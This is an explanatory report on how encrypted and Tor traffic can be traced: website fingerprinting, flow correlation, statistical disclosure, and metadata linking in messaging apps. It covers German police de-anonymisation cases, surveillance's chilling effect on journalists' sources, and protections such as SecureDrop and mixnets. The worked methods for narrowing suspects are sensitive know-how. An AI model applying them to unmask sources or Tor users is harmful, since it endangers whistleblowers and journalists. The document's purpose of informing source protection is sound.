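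Using Tor can itself attract suspicion. In December 2013, a Harvard student emailed bomb threats through Tor to avoid an exam. The university found that he had used Tor on its wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived, and he confessed when the FBI questioned him. Few people on that network were using Tor, so investigators could find him without breaking it. An employee who uses Tor on an office network to contact a journalist could be identified the same way.

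### Guessing which site someone visited

Website fingerprinting requires only one observation point, close to the user. The observer could be the internet provider, the owner of the office network or whoever runs the user's Tor guard relay. The observer loads the pages of interest many times through Tor, trains a classifier on the resulting traffic, and then looks for the same patterns in the user's traffic.

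Early results came from closed-world tests, in which every visit was to a site on a fixed list. In 2018, a neural network called Deep Fingerprinting picked the right site out of 95 about 98 percent of the time. Real users can visit any site, so researchers also run open-world tests, in which most visits are to unlisted sites and the classifier must distinguish them from visits to listed ones.

Giovanni Cherubin and colleagues first tested the method on real Tor users' traffic in 2022. Accuracy could exceed 95 percent with a list of five popular sites but stayed below 60 percent with a list of 100. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024) describes GTT23, a dataset of 13.9 million genuine Tor circuits in which sites appear as often as Tor users visited them. Deng, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) that attacks with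 over 90 percent accuracy in controlled tests are hard to apply directly in practice, where several difficulties, such as changing pages and multiple open tabs, occur at once.

Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They ran a guard in Canada and recorded real users' traffic patterns, without saving the users' addresses or trying to work out which sites they visited. They also had their own computers in Canada, Australia and Britain load 103 chosen pages through the guard. They then tested whether a classifier could pick out the chosen pages from the real users' traffic.

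They argue that Cherubin and colleagues weakened the attacker by training on whole websites instead of individual pages, and sometimes on as few as ten examples. The table gives their results for Deep Fingerprinting, assuming ten visits to other pages for every visit to a chosen page.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory data | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Real background traffic, observer runs the guard | 95.6% | 92.2% |
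| Real background traffic, observer on the user's connection | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Real background traffic, classifier six months old | 83.6% | 58.0% |
| Page load split between two guards, observer runs one | 55.8% | 28.7% |

In the two real-traffic tests with a fresh classifier and no splitting, the researchers trained the classifier on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada. A newer method that relies heavily on timing did slightly better than Deep Fingerprinting in the laboratory, but found only 3 percent of the chosen visits after this change of location. A slower connection affects Deep Fingerprinting less because it uses only the order of incoming and outgoing data.

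Tor introduced the splitting in the last row to make browsing faster. It doesn't protect against an internet provider, which still sees both parts of the traffic. It also protects less against the faster of the two guards, because Tor sends more of the page through that guard.

The test was still easier than real surveillance in some ways. The background traffic was real, but automated visits loaded the chosen pages one at a time. The researchers also discarded circuits that carried less than about 100 kilobytes, since none of their chosen pages was that small. A plain page for submitting documents might be smaller, so an attacker looking for it could not discard the small circuits and would have far more traffic to sort through.

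The assumed base rate was also very high. One visit in 11 was to a chosen page, but a source may open a tips page once among thousands of other pages. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge for open-world tests. In one of Shadbeh and colleagues' experiments, Deep Fingerprinting caught 90 percent of visits to chosen pages with a false positive rate of about 0.2 percent. If the agency's staff loaded 10,000 other pages through Tor and the engineer opened the tips page once, the classifier would raise about 20 false alarms, and each alarm would have about a 4 percent chance of being right.

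Repeated alarms about one person would be stronger evidence, unless that person often visited a harmless page that resembled the tips page. As with phone records, even a weak match could help narrow a short list of suspects, for example if only two of the 40 employees who had opened the lead report used Tor.

There is little evidence about whistleblowing sites in particular. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that automated visits represent these sites well because many are static pages, which look much the same each time they load, but they don't report testing any whistleblowing sites. In 2017 Rebekah Overdorf and colleagues tested 482 onion services and found such large differences between sites that average accuracy was a poor guide to the risk to any one of them. Shadbeh and colleagues also found large differences. Six of their 103 pages, including one belonging to a non-governmental organisation,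 stayed below 75 percent recall even with 200 training visits each. A newsroom would have to test its own page to know how recognisable it is.

### Matching traffic at the two ends of Tor

Flow correlation compares traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it. If the newspaper's website sends an exit relay three bursts of data separated by pauses of two and five seconds, and the engineer's computer receives three bursts with nearly the same pauses just afterward, the two flows probably belong to the same connection. The observer must see the traffic at both ends, but doesn't have to know in advance what the page looks like.

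DeepCorr, from 2018, used a neural network to score every pair of flows, which became very slow as the number of flows grew. DeepCoFFEA, from 2022, turned each flow into embeddings, which were faster to compare. It trained with a triplet loss, as Creţu and colleagues did for phone records. Instead of comparing every pair, Hong and colleagues searched for each flow's nearest neighbours. With about 200,000 flows at each end, their search took 39 seconds, compared with 573 for DeepCoFFEA, excluding the time to compute the embeddings.

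They also simulated how much traffic different observers could see. Observers can run their own relays or watch the networks and exchange points that carry traffic to and from other people's relays.

| Observer | Share of Tor circuits visible at both ends |
|---|---|
| Operator of relays with 1.05% of Tor's bandwidth | 0.024% |
| Operator of relays with 2.1% of Tor's bandwidth | 0.09% |
| Best-placed single network | 2.9% |
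| Amsterdam internet exchange | 12.9% |

These percentages are for a single observer, and a government that could get data from several networks would see more. But the percentages may also be too high, because Hong and colleagues predicted the routes that data takes, and *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) notes that such predictions are known to overestimate the risk to Tor users. That study used probes to measure actual routes and still identified a few networks that could unmask users.

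An observer who sees both ends of a connection can still match them incorrectly. In Hong and colleagues' simulation, the operator with 1.05 percent of the bandwidth saw 13,889 flows on the entry side and 36,300 on the exit side within ten minutes. Only 352 of the 504 million possible pairs were real. Even a false positive rate of one in a million would produce about 500 false matches, more than the real ones.

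The researchers measured accuracy with a score that is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.96 in the laboratory, where every flow had a partner, and 0.53 at the simulated base rate. DeepCoFFEA fell from 0.94 to 0.42. The researchers concluded that the rarity of real matches has replaced computing power as the main obstacle to large-scale flow correlation.

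In *RECTor*, Wu, Divakaran and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller but difficult case, with 500 flows at each end and many unmatched flows from the same websites as the matched ones. When only a tenth of the flows had a match, their method found 70 percent of the真 matches, or 35, at a false positive rate of 20 percent. If that rate applies to the 450 flows without a match, the method would also produce 90 wrong matches. If it applies to every possible pair, the method would produce about 50,000 wrong matches.

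A leak investigation could avoid much of this problem by starting with a few suspects. Suppose three agency employees were using Tor when someone sent documents to the newspaper, and 20 Tor connections reached the newspaper's site around that time. The investigator would have 60 pairs to compare instead of 504 million, but would still need records from both ends, which an employer acting alone is unlikely to have.

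Those records may not need to be detailed. Internet providers routinely keep summaries of traffic, which may count only one packet in 1,000 and be totalled once a minute. In 2014 the Tor Project, the non-profit that develops Tor, argued that attacks using such summaries would not work on a large scale. In one published test, investigators would have had six false positives in 90 trials. Each trial had only about 900 candidates, and a real search could involve millions.

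*On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with live Tor data in which NetFlow traffic summaries were enough to locate a chosen onion service if the attacker could also make its traffic rise and fall in a recognisable way. This is easier with an onion service than with an ordinary user, because anyone can contact the service. Finding a newspaper's onion service reveals little, since everyone knows who runs it. The danger to a source is much greater if the source's own computer is the onion service, as happens with some messaging and file-sharing programs.

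### Averaging over many messages

Systems that can tolerate delay can hide timing better than Tor. A mix collects messages, shuffles them and sends them on in batches, so an observer can't match an incoming message to an outgoing one. But people tend to write to the same contacts repeatedly, and the statistical disclosure attack exploits this.

In each round, the observer must see who sends messages into the mix and who receives messages from it. *Statistical Disclosure* (2017) explains that an earlier version of the attack required solving a very hard computational problem to identify the exact set of contacts. In 2003, George Danezis proposed using averages instead.

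Suppose each round delivers ten messages, and in some rounds the engineer sends one of them. The observer uses the rounds in which she sends nothing to learn what share of everyone else's messages each person usually receives. When she sends a message, the other nine should follow the same pattern, so any messages beyond what that pattern predicts are probably hers.

| Recipient | Usual share of messages | Expected from nine messages | Average received when she sends | Left over |
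|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline | 40% | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Reporter | 5% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Her brother | 2% | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Everyone else | 53% | 4.77 | 4.77 | 0 |

An estimated 40 percent of her messages go to the reporter and 60 percent to her brother. The helpline receives more messages than either of them, but no more than usual, so subtracting the usual volume removes it.

Real averages would be noisier. Over four rounds, chance would typically move the reporter's figure by about 0.4, as much as the signal itself, but over 100 rounds by only about 0.08. A source who sends one message is therefore fairly safe from this attack, while one who writes every week for two years is not. The background can also mislead if the engineer usually writes on days when the reporter has published a big story, because other readers may be writing to the reporter then too.

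*A Least Squares Approach to the Static Traffic Analysis* (2019) adapted the calculation to mixes that hold some messages back for later rounds, and *Meet the Family of Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (2019) proposed two variants that outperformed earlier ones. Most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation, so no one has measured whether the attack becomes less accurate on real traffic, as website fingerprinting does. Researchers have since adapted the attack to Signal, which makes it relevant to ordinary phones.

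### Linking people who use messaging apps

Signal's sealed sender feature hides a message's sender from Signal's server, but the server still needs the recipient's identity to deliver the message. When the engineer's message reaches the reporter, the reporter's phone automatically sends back a receipt, so the server handles a message to the reporter and, a moment later, one to the engineer. Thousands of other people may receive messages in the same second, but only the engineer is likely to do so every time.

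In 2021, Ian Martiny and colleagues used theory and simulations to show that Signal's server could link two people in this way after as few as five messages. *Poster: No safety in numbers* (2023) extended the attack to groups of three or more and noted that users can't turn off the delivery receipts that make it work. The observer would have to control or monitor the server while people are using it. Demanding Signal's stored records later would not be enough, because the company keeps so few.

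An internet provider can try something similar from outside. In a 2020 study of Telegram, WhatsApp and Signal, Alireza Bahramali and colleagues compared the bursts in a person's encrypted traffic with the times and sizes of posts in a particular channel to infer whether the person belonged to the channel or ran it. They reported 94 percent accuracy with 15 minutes of Telegram traffic, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, checking all 2,000 water agency employees would wrongly flag about two.

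If someone sends chat messages through Tor, an observer may first have to distinguish them from other traffic. Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Behavioral Information Leakage in Darknet Traffic*, tried to tell apart chat, email, video and other activities inside Tor. Using a dataset from 2020, their classifier scored 0.72 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Old data can be a serious problem in this field. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed related classifiers, which read the raw contents of packets and were meant for encrypted traffic. They found that most had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because their datasets were so old.

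### Known use in Russia and Germany

In July 2023 *The New York Times* reported on documents from Russian surveillance companies that supply the country's security services. One product, NetBeholder, could reportedly detect when someone made a call or sent a file on Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram, and use this to map who was in contact with whom, though it could not read the messages. Russia can collect the necessary data because its internet providers must give the security services access to their networks.

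The claim is plausible, since Bahramali and colleagues' method needs much the same data. But a company selling surveillance tools has good reason to exaggerate, and the newspaper's account did not include an error rate. The account is much better evidence of what the companies offered than of how well the product worked.

The German evidence is stronger because it comes from criminal investigations. In September 2024 the German television programmes Panorama and STRG_F reported that police had identified Tor users while investigating child sexual abuse material. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, reviewed some of the documents and describes four identifications in *Law enforcement undermines Tor*. In two, police found the relay that connected a suspect to Tor, and in the other two they found the entry relay used by the messaging program Ricochet, according to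 *Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services* (Kohrt, 2024). One of the targets ran the abuse forum Boystown. Investigators compared the timing of traffic and did not exploit a security flaw in Tor, according to heise online's *Boystown investigations*.

Finding a guard doesn't identify the person using it, so police still needed a list of its users. A Frankfurt court ordered the phone and internet company Telefónica to report every customer who connected to a particular relay. The order allowed up to three months of reporting, but police had what they needed after a few days.

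The Tor Project replied in a blog post, *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024), that it believed police had unmasked one user of an old version of Ricochet, a long-retired program. Ricochet made each user's computer an onion service, so others could see when the user was online. Police could compare those times with the times when people connected to the guard, which had few users.

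Suppose 500 people used the guard and each was online half the time. If the suspect was online at ten separate moments, on average only about 500 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.5, of the others would have been online at all ten. Investigators use the same process of elimination with access logs, and none of the German accounts mentions machine learning.

isabela and pavel added that Tor had since introduced protections that make it harder to find a user's guard, and that a maintained successor to Ricochet had included them since June 2022. They considered people who use Tor Browser for short periods less vulnerable, because this kind of comparison takes time. But the reporters had not shown the Tor Project the documents, so it was partly guessing about how police had done it. When the broadcaster Deutsche Welle suggested that the attack had also worked against newer onion services, the project could say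 only that the affected service had probably lacked the protections.

No publicly documented case shows that investigators found a journalist's source by analysing encrypted traffic in any of these ways. The closest is the case of Natalie Edwards, the US Treasury official, but the FBI probably got its counts of her encrypted messages from the app's operator rather than inferring them from the traffic. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because such operations can stay secret. The German operations took place between 2019 and 2021, as far as the Tor Project knows, and the public learned the details only because reporters obtained the files.

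## What surveillance does to sources and reporting

People considering talking to a reporter rarely know which of these methods an investigator would use, or how well it would work. Some may stay silent because they fear a tool their employer doesn't have, while others may call a reporter without knowing that access logs could help identify them.

Researchers have looked for this effect by interviewing and surveying journalists, counting incidents, and comparing people's behaviour before and after the public learned of a surveillance programme. Nearly all the evidence concerns surveillance or leak investigations in general. None of the main studies separates fear of machine learning from fear of an ordinary demand for phone records.

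### What journalists describe in interviews

The best-known interview study, Human Rights Watch's *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. Researchers from Human Rights Watch and the ACLU interviewed 92 people in the United States, including 46 journalists, most of whom had covered intelligence, national security or law enforcement.

Many of these journalists reported that sources had become less willing to talk, even about unclassified subjects. Jonathan Landay of McClatchy Newspapers had a longtime source who refused to discuss something they both knew was unclassified. Another journalist described a source whose employer found signs of contact with reporters a year after it happened. The employer fired the source, who had not leaked anything classified. One reporter found that even retired officials had become reluctant to talk because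 they could still be prosecuted, although they no longer had jobs to lose.

New sources were the hardest to win. Barton Gellman, who has won several Pulitzer Prizes, explained that by the time a reporter and a source are ready to discuss anything sensitive, their early calls and emails have already linked them. Switching to an anonymous account then doesn't remove the link.

The journalists most often blamed a combination of surveillance and the Obama administration's campaign against leaks, which had produced eight prosecutions, compared with three under all previous presidents combined. A few had seen little or no effect, including one who covered the Supreme Court and another who covered state politics, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the subject a journalist covers. One national security reporter thought intelligence sources were the most nervous, followed by sources on terrorism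 and the Justice Department, and then military sources.

These accounts are detailed and fairly consistent, but the 46 journalists were not a random sample, and both organisations were campaigning against mass surveillance. The study also relied mainly on journalists to explain why other people had stopped talking.

Shelton (2015), in *The Role of Corporate and Government Surveillance in Shifting Journalistic Information Security*, found less change in daily practice. In 30 interviews with journalists and press advocates, most sources were described as routine and not needing strict confidentiality. Many journalists still preferred texts and phone calls for convenience, sometimes even when they worried about exposing a source.

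After the FBI searched reporter Hannah Natanson's home in January 2026, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press interviewed more than a dozen reporters and editors for *Journalists say unprecedented FBI raid on reporter's home will have 'widespread ramifications'* (2026). Six said sources seemed more skittish, and an editor described one source who stopped responding after long conversations with a reporter. A few national security reporters noticed no difference, and several journalists said their sources were indignant rather than intimidated.

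Seven of the journalists were relying more on in-person meetings or pen and paper, which slows reporting even if they lose no sources. Many attributed their sources' nervousness to the administration's general hostility to the press as well as to the search.

Some sources stay silent for reasons that have little to do with surveillance. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Journalists warn of silenced sources* describes a panel where reporters discussed people who feared retaliation from the federal government. One reporter's sources backed out because they depended on federal funding. Better encryption would not have helped a source who planned to speak under their own name.

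### What surveys add

In December 2014 the Pew Research Center ran an online survey of 671 members of Investigative Reporters and Editors. About two thirds believed that the US government had probably collected data from their phones, emails or online communications, according to Common Dreams' *Two Out of Three Investigative Journalists in US Believe They're Being Spied* (2015). The share was 71 percent among those who covered national security, foreign affairs or the federal government. Very few respondents could have known whether their belief was right.

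The survey's questions about behaviour are more useful. The Global Investigative Journalism Network reports that in the previous year, 49 percent of respondents had changed how they stored or shared sensitive documents. Of the 454 who identified as reporters, 38 percent had changed how they communicated with sources.

A third of the reporters told Pew Research Center that it had become harder to find sources who would speak on the record. Sources' willingness to speak off the record had changed less. Some people may therefore have moved from speaking openly to speaking in confidence, which would make source protection more important.

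The largest international survey is the Worlds of Journalism Study, run by academics. Its latest round reached 30,890 journalists in 73 countries between 2021 and 2024, according to Safety of Journalists, an index based on the results. The study aims for representative samples, which makes it less likely than a survey of volunteers to overstate the problem. *Safety and Work-related Risks*, by Slavtcheva-Petkova, Ramaprasad and colleagues, explains that this was the first round to include questions about safety, so it can't show whether digital threats have increased.

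Its Latin American part covered more than 4,000 journalists in 11 countries. Marquez reports in *Survey finds surveillance and job insecurity commonplace for journalists across Latin America* that 27 percent said they had faced some form of surveillance in the previous five years. This figure too depends on what the journalists noticed. They could report seeing a car outside their house, but would not know to report that their phone company had quietly handed over a list of their calls.

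Recent American surveys show that access to sources is a widespread problem, but they don't isolate the cause. *Many Will Persist* (2025) cites a survey in which almost 70 percent of journalists covering state governments named limited access to records or sources among their greatest challenges. Journalists could give that answer because officials ignore their records requests or because whistleblowers are afraid to talk.

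### Counts of legal orders and threats

By late July 2026, 18 months into President Trump's second term, the Justice Department had issued 15 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026). It had issued 13 subpoenas in Biden's four years and nine in Trump's first term. The purpose also changed. Only one of the 13 under Biden was for a leak investigation, which had begun during Trump's first term.

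According to the newsletter's itemised list, two of the 15 orders were arrest warrants unrelated to leaks, and the other 13 came from three leak investigations. Seven of the 13 went to *The New York Times* and its reporters over the stories about the president's plane.

The totals also depend on which subpoenas are counted. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How subpoenas against journalists threaten press freedom* (2026) cites the same tracker for only one subpoena in Trump's first term and three in Biden's. The committee was discussing orders for journalists to testify, so it probably left out demands for records held by phone companies. It counted at least 10 journalists subpoenaed in publicly reported cases since January 2026. Both organisations describe a sharp rise, which makes the trend more reliable than any one total.

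Counts can miss secret orders. The July list has no entry for the demand for Matthew Cole's phone records, which was not revealed until November. A low total can mean either that a government seeks few records or that it keeps its demands secret.

In Europe, 15 press-freedom organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and the Committee to Protect Journalists, use a platform run by the Council of Europe to publish alerts about serious threats. They published 344 alerts in 2025, up from 266 the year before, according to the Council of Europe's *Press freedom report* (2026). The largest category, with 90 alerts, was attacks on journalists' physical safety, and most of the alerts have little to do with identifying sources.

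*On the Tipping Point* (2026), the annual report of the Council of Europe's Safety of Journalists Platform, describes attempts to infect the phones of two Serbian investigative journalists with Pegasus, a spyware program, and the use of another spyware program, Graphite, against journalists in Italy. Spyware can expose sources by copying everything on a phone. The report's section on surveillance also covers traditional methods such as phone tapping, but not machine learning.

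A study by the International Federation of Journalists, published in April 2026, also concentrates on surveillance tools. It used interviews with journalists and cybersecurity experts and technical investigations from 2021 to 2025, according to Christian Daily International's *Press freedom groups warn of rising surveillance, attacks on journalists*. Such evidence can establish that a phone was infected, but not how many people then decided not to call its owner.

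UNESCO, the UN agency responsible for press freedom, has studied the subject through law and expert ratings. Its 2017 study of source protection, by the journalism researcher Julie Posetti, reviewed 121 countries and found that 84 had seen notable changes between 2007 and 2015, mostly for the worse. The study documented weaker legal protection, which gives sources good reason to be afraid, but it could not measure how many sources stayed silent.

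UNESCO's *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2025) reports that self-censorship in the media rose by 63 percent between 2012 and 2024. The figure comes from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate conditions in each country, so it reflects a change in ratings rather than the number of stories journalists dropped. Violence, lawsuits and pressure from owners can also cause self-censorship, and UNESCO does not attribute the rise to surveillance. The report discusses AI mainly as a tool for generating and moderating content.

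### Behaviour before and after

A stronger design compares what people did before and after they learned about surveillance, rather than relying on their own explanations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker did this with Google searches around the time of the Snowden disclosures. According to Shelton, searches for terms on a US government list of sensitive words fell by about 2 percent in the following months, while searches for less sensitive terms rose. That rise makes a general decline in Google use an unlikely explanation for the drop.

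An average drop of 2 percent can hide a large effect on a few people. The total would have fallen by the same amount if one searcher in 50 had stopped looking up sensitive subjects altogether and nobody else had changed. Potential whistleblowers are also a tiny, unusual group with much more to lose than most search engine users. The study shows that publicity about surveillance can change behaviour, but its percentage can't be used to estimate the effect on sources.

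Natanson stopped receiving tips after the FBI search. In a court declaration described in The Dissenter's *Reporter Raided By FBI Lost Contact With Over 1,000 Sources*, she estimated that she had previously received between dozens and more than 100 a day.

The FBI had taken the reporter's phone and computers, and she had lost access to her Signal account and its more than 1,200 contacts. The drop in tips may therefore not reflect fear, since even a source who was not afraid could not have reached her on Signal. A better test of fear would be whether tips to her colleagues, who still had their phones, fell in the same weeks. The declaration is still strong evidence of harm, because a seizure can cut a reporter off from sources whether or not it frightens them.

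### Sources who never come forward

If the water agency engineer decides not to call, the reporter has no record of the lost source and may not even know that the report on lead exists. Interviews and surveys can identify sources who withdraw, but they mostly miss people who never made contact, who may be the larger group.

Surveys can also exaggerate how many reporters worry about surveillance, because worried reporters may be more likely to respond. Suppose 200 of 1,000 investigative reporters are worried. If 60 percent of them answer a questionnaire about surveillance and only 20 percent of the others do, 120 of the 280 replies will come from worried reporters, which is 43 percent instead of 20. Forbidden Stories' *Exclusive Global Survey* covered more than 200 journalists, all of whom had received threats. This is a sensible way to learn what threatened journalists need, but it can't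 show how common threats are. Surveys can also understate the harm, because reporters who gave up a sensitive subject when their sources disappeared may no longer be among those surveyed.

Even so, people continue to leak. In April 2026 *The Atlantic* published allegations about FBI Director Kash Patel's drinking, citing more than two dozen confidential sources. Patel denies the allegations and has sued. The stories about the president's plane appeared three months later. After the government withdrew its subpoenas over them, a lawyer for the *Times* told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the newspaper would "not be deterred".

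Fear of an employer can even push people towards the press. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, some of *The Atlantic*'s sources were afraid to use official whistleblower channels because of how Patel treated people he considered disloyal. One reporter's sources in the federal government had accepted the risk.

Continued leaks are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem, because a story may need only one person to start it. If *n* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of telling a reporter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

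1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose surveillance cuts each person's willingness to talk from 30 percent to 10 percent.

| People who know the secret | Chance that someone talks, at 30% | Chance that someone talks, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

In every row, surveillance has silenced two thirds of the people who would have talked. A secret known to 50 people still comes out almost every time, while one known to a single person comes out a third as often as before. Severe deterrence could therefore leave the number of stories about scandals that many people know about almost unchanged. The stories most likely to disappear are those that only a few people could tell, and these people also have the smallest anonymity sets.

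The real probabilities are unknown, and colleagues influence each other, so the table can't be used to estimate how many stories the public has lost. The interviews make it fairly likely that fear of exposure silences some sources on national security and intelligence. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many sources it silences, and there is less evidence for other subjects.

### Harm to people wrongly suspected

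A false lead can hurt someone long before a court considers it. In the 2017 leak investigations, agents read the emails of a congressional staffer who probably had not leaked anything. The NSA labelled Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, and he had to deny it publicly.

Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, faced charges related to espionage after he communicated with a reporter about wasteful spending. Just before the trial, the government dropped the major counts in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. According to Human Rights Watch, the judge criticised prosecutors for putting him through "four years of hell".

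Defending a case is expensive for innocent and guilty people alike. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, eventually pleaded guilty to disclosing classified information. By then he had lost his job and his marriage, and his family had spent their savings and sold their house to pay his legal fees.

Journalists can also become suspects because of how they work. In 2023 the Romanian reporter Victor Ilie went undercover to expose corruption, posing as a client offering a bribe. Anti-corruption agents followed him for two months, photographed him outside his newsroom and tapped his phone, according to the Council of Europe's Safety of Journalists Platform. The tap would also have let them hear any source who phoned him during that time. They closed the case for lack of evidence of criminal intent.

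No organisation publishes a count of people wrongly suspected of leaking. Many of these people could not report it, because an employee who loses a promotion or a security clearance may not learn why.

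## Tools and practices that protect sources

Sources can't stop investigators from comparing records, so protective tools and practices limit the records available. Some tools hide a source's contact with a journalist from anyone watching the network, and others store so little data that the company running them has almost nothing to hand over. Workplace records are the hardest to avoid because the employer often has them before the source contacts anyone.

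### SecureDrop

SecureDrop is free software that news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources. The programmer Aaron Swartz began writing it in 2011, and Freedom of the Press Foundation has maintained it since October 2013. Myers (2025), in *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop*, explains the design that newsrooms have used since then. Suppose the water agency engineer sends the lead report this way:

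1. She opens the newspaper's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser.
2. She uploads the report. The server encrypts it so that only the newsroom can read it, and gives her a random seven-word passphrase, which she needs in order to return for a reply.
3. A journalist downloads the encrypted file, also through Tor.
4. The journalist copies it to a separate computer that never connects to the internet, and decrypts it there.

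The offline computer protects the source as well as the newsroom. If a journalist opened a booby-trapped document on a computer with internet access, the document could alert whoever made it that the newsroom had received it. The newer SecureDrop Workstation replaces the two computers with one laptop, whose operating system divides it into isolated compartments. The journalist opens documents in a compartment with no internet access. This saves a lot of carrying files between computers, but the isolation now depends on software.

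Each newsroom that uses SecureDrop keeps the servers on its own premises, so investigators have to demand the data from the newsroom rather than from a phone or email company that might comply in secret. According to SecureDrop's documentation, the servers don't record a source's internet address or browser. They do store the date and time of each source's latest message, but overwrite them when the source writes again.

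Using Tor can still make the engineer stand out, so she should avoid the office network. Myers recommends connecting from a public place, such as a library or café. She should also leave her phone at home, since its location records could show that she went there.

Another weakness of SecureDrop's current design is that the server encrypts the engineer's report only after receiving it, so someone who took over the server could read new submissions. Her browser could encrypt the report first, but it would need to run code sent by the server, which SecureDrop asks sources to turn off for safety.

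SecureDrop's developers have designed a new protocol with end-to-end encryption. They first tried Signal's protocol, but that requires each person's device to store a changing set of keys, and SecureDrop is supposed to leave nothing on a source's computer. The server could store the keys in encrypted form, but Myers points out that a SecureDrop server might have only one or two users a day, so a new encrypted file would reveal that a new source had written.

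In the new protocol, everyone who connects receives 500 encrypted "clues". If 12 messages are waiting, 12 of the clues lead to messages and the other 488 are dummies. If one message is for the engineer, she can decrypt one clue and use it to fetch the message. Anyone else gets 500 unreadable clues, as they would on a day with no messages. The server makes new clues for every request, so an observer who collects them each day can't tell when a message arrives.

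In *The SecureDrop Protocol*, Berra, Linker and colleagues (2026) analysed the design with an automated prover and mathematical proofs. They also found it fast enough to run in a browser. The design would let newsrooms rent servers instead of keeping them in the office. The Freedom of the Press Foundation planned to begin integrating it in 2026. The foundation is also developing a way for browsers to check that the server has sent the genuine code, according to its *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025).

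*Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* (Femmer and Sesterhenn, 2026) describes a February 2026 audit of the new application that journalists use to read submissions. The auditors found four vulnerabilities, none of them high or critical. The most serious would let an attacker read journalists' replies, but only after taking over the compartment of the laptop that communicates with the server, a step the auditors thought was probably very difficult. They recommended a separate audit of the server, where a break-in would do the most damage. The results are therefore good evidence about the journalist's laptop but don't establish how well the whole system hides a source.

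SecureDrop also takes money and patience. Its documentation estimates that the hardware costs $2,000 to $3,000 and recommends allowing at least a week for installation and testing. Training a group of journalists takes at least another day. Installation used to be harder. Experts who audited the software in 2013 spent 30 hours trying to install it and gave up, according to Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*. In a later study of newsrooms, nearly everyone thought checking the inbox was worthwhile even though it was often tedious, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

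For *CoverDrop White Paper*, Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025) interviewed five journalists at *The Guardian*, a British newspaper, and found similar problems. The newspaper's reporters don't have direct access to SecureDrop because it is too complex. A small team with more technical skill passes messages between them and their sources, which slows every reply. A frightened source who hears nothing for days may turn to a faster but less safe channel.

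### Padding, mixing and cover traffic

Systems that hide timing better than Tor combine three techniques. Padding makes all messages the same size, so an encrypted one-line question looks the same as an encrypted paragraph. Mixing holds messages back and releases them in shuffled batches. Cover traffic consists of dummy messages that an observer can't tell from real ones.

Stronger anonymity requires either more delay or more bandwidth. If a mix receives 60 real messages an hour, each from a different person, it needs an hour to collect a batch with 60 possible senders. It can fill the batch sooner if other users send dummy messages, but these use extra bandwidth.

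| Time between batches | Real messages in a batch | Dummies needed in a batch | Dummies needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 59 | 3,540 |

The dummy messages have to come from other users' devices. If the mix created them itself, they would hide how many real messages it delivered, but the engineer might still be the only person who had sent the mix anything in that minute.

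Cover traffic also helps against an observer who watches for months. If the engineer's phone sends the same amount of data whether or not she has written a message, the observer has no difference to measure in a statistical disclosure attack.

A mix network passes each message through several servers, called mixes, run by different operators. An operator could secretly record which incoming message became which outgoing one at its own mix, but that record alone would not link the sender to the recipient. *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (2026) describes the first protocol for running a hidden website inside Nym, an existing mix network, and mentions whistleblowing as a possible use. The researchers tested the protocol by loading pages from 118 websites and did not test it with real sources.

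Messaging systems that hide metadata all need many users. *Express* (2019), a paper on one such system, argues that the system would fail if only journalists and their sources used it, because using it would identify them. It proposes that news websites make their visitors' browsers send dummy messages to hide the real ones.

Suppose a newspaper receives one tip from someone in a region where an investigator can watch everyone's internet connection. If 20 people in the region use the newspaper's tip tool, each has a 5 percent chance of being the source, and the investigator could question them all. If the tip came through a news app that sends identical traffic from the phones of 100,000 users, the anonymity set (the group of people who could be the source) is 5,000 times larger, and each person has only a 0.001 percent chance of being the source.

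An access log can undo much of this advantage. Suppose the investigator also knows that the source is one of the 40 employees who opened the lead report. About 10 percent of the region uses the app, so about four of the engineer's 39 colleagues on the list would have it, leaving roughly five suspects. With the smaller tool, the expected number of colleagues using it is 39 × 19 / 1,000,000, or 0.0007, so she would almost certainly be the only suspect. If the investigator doesn't know how the tip arrived, knowing who has the app doesn't narrow the list of 40.

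### CoverDrop

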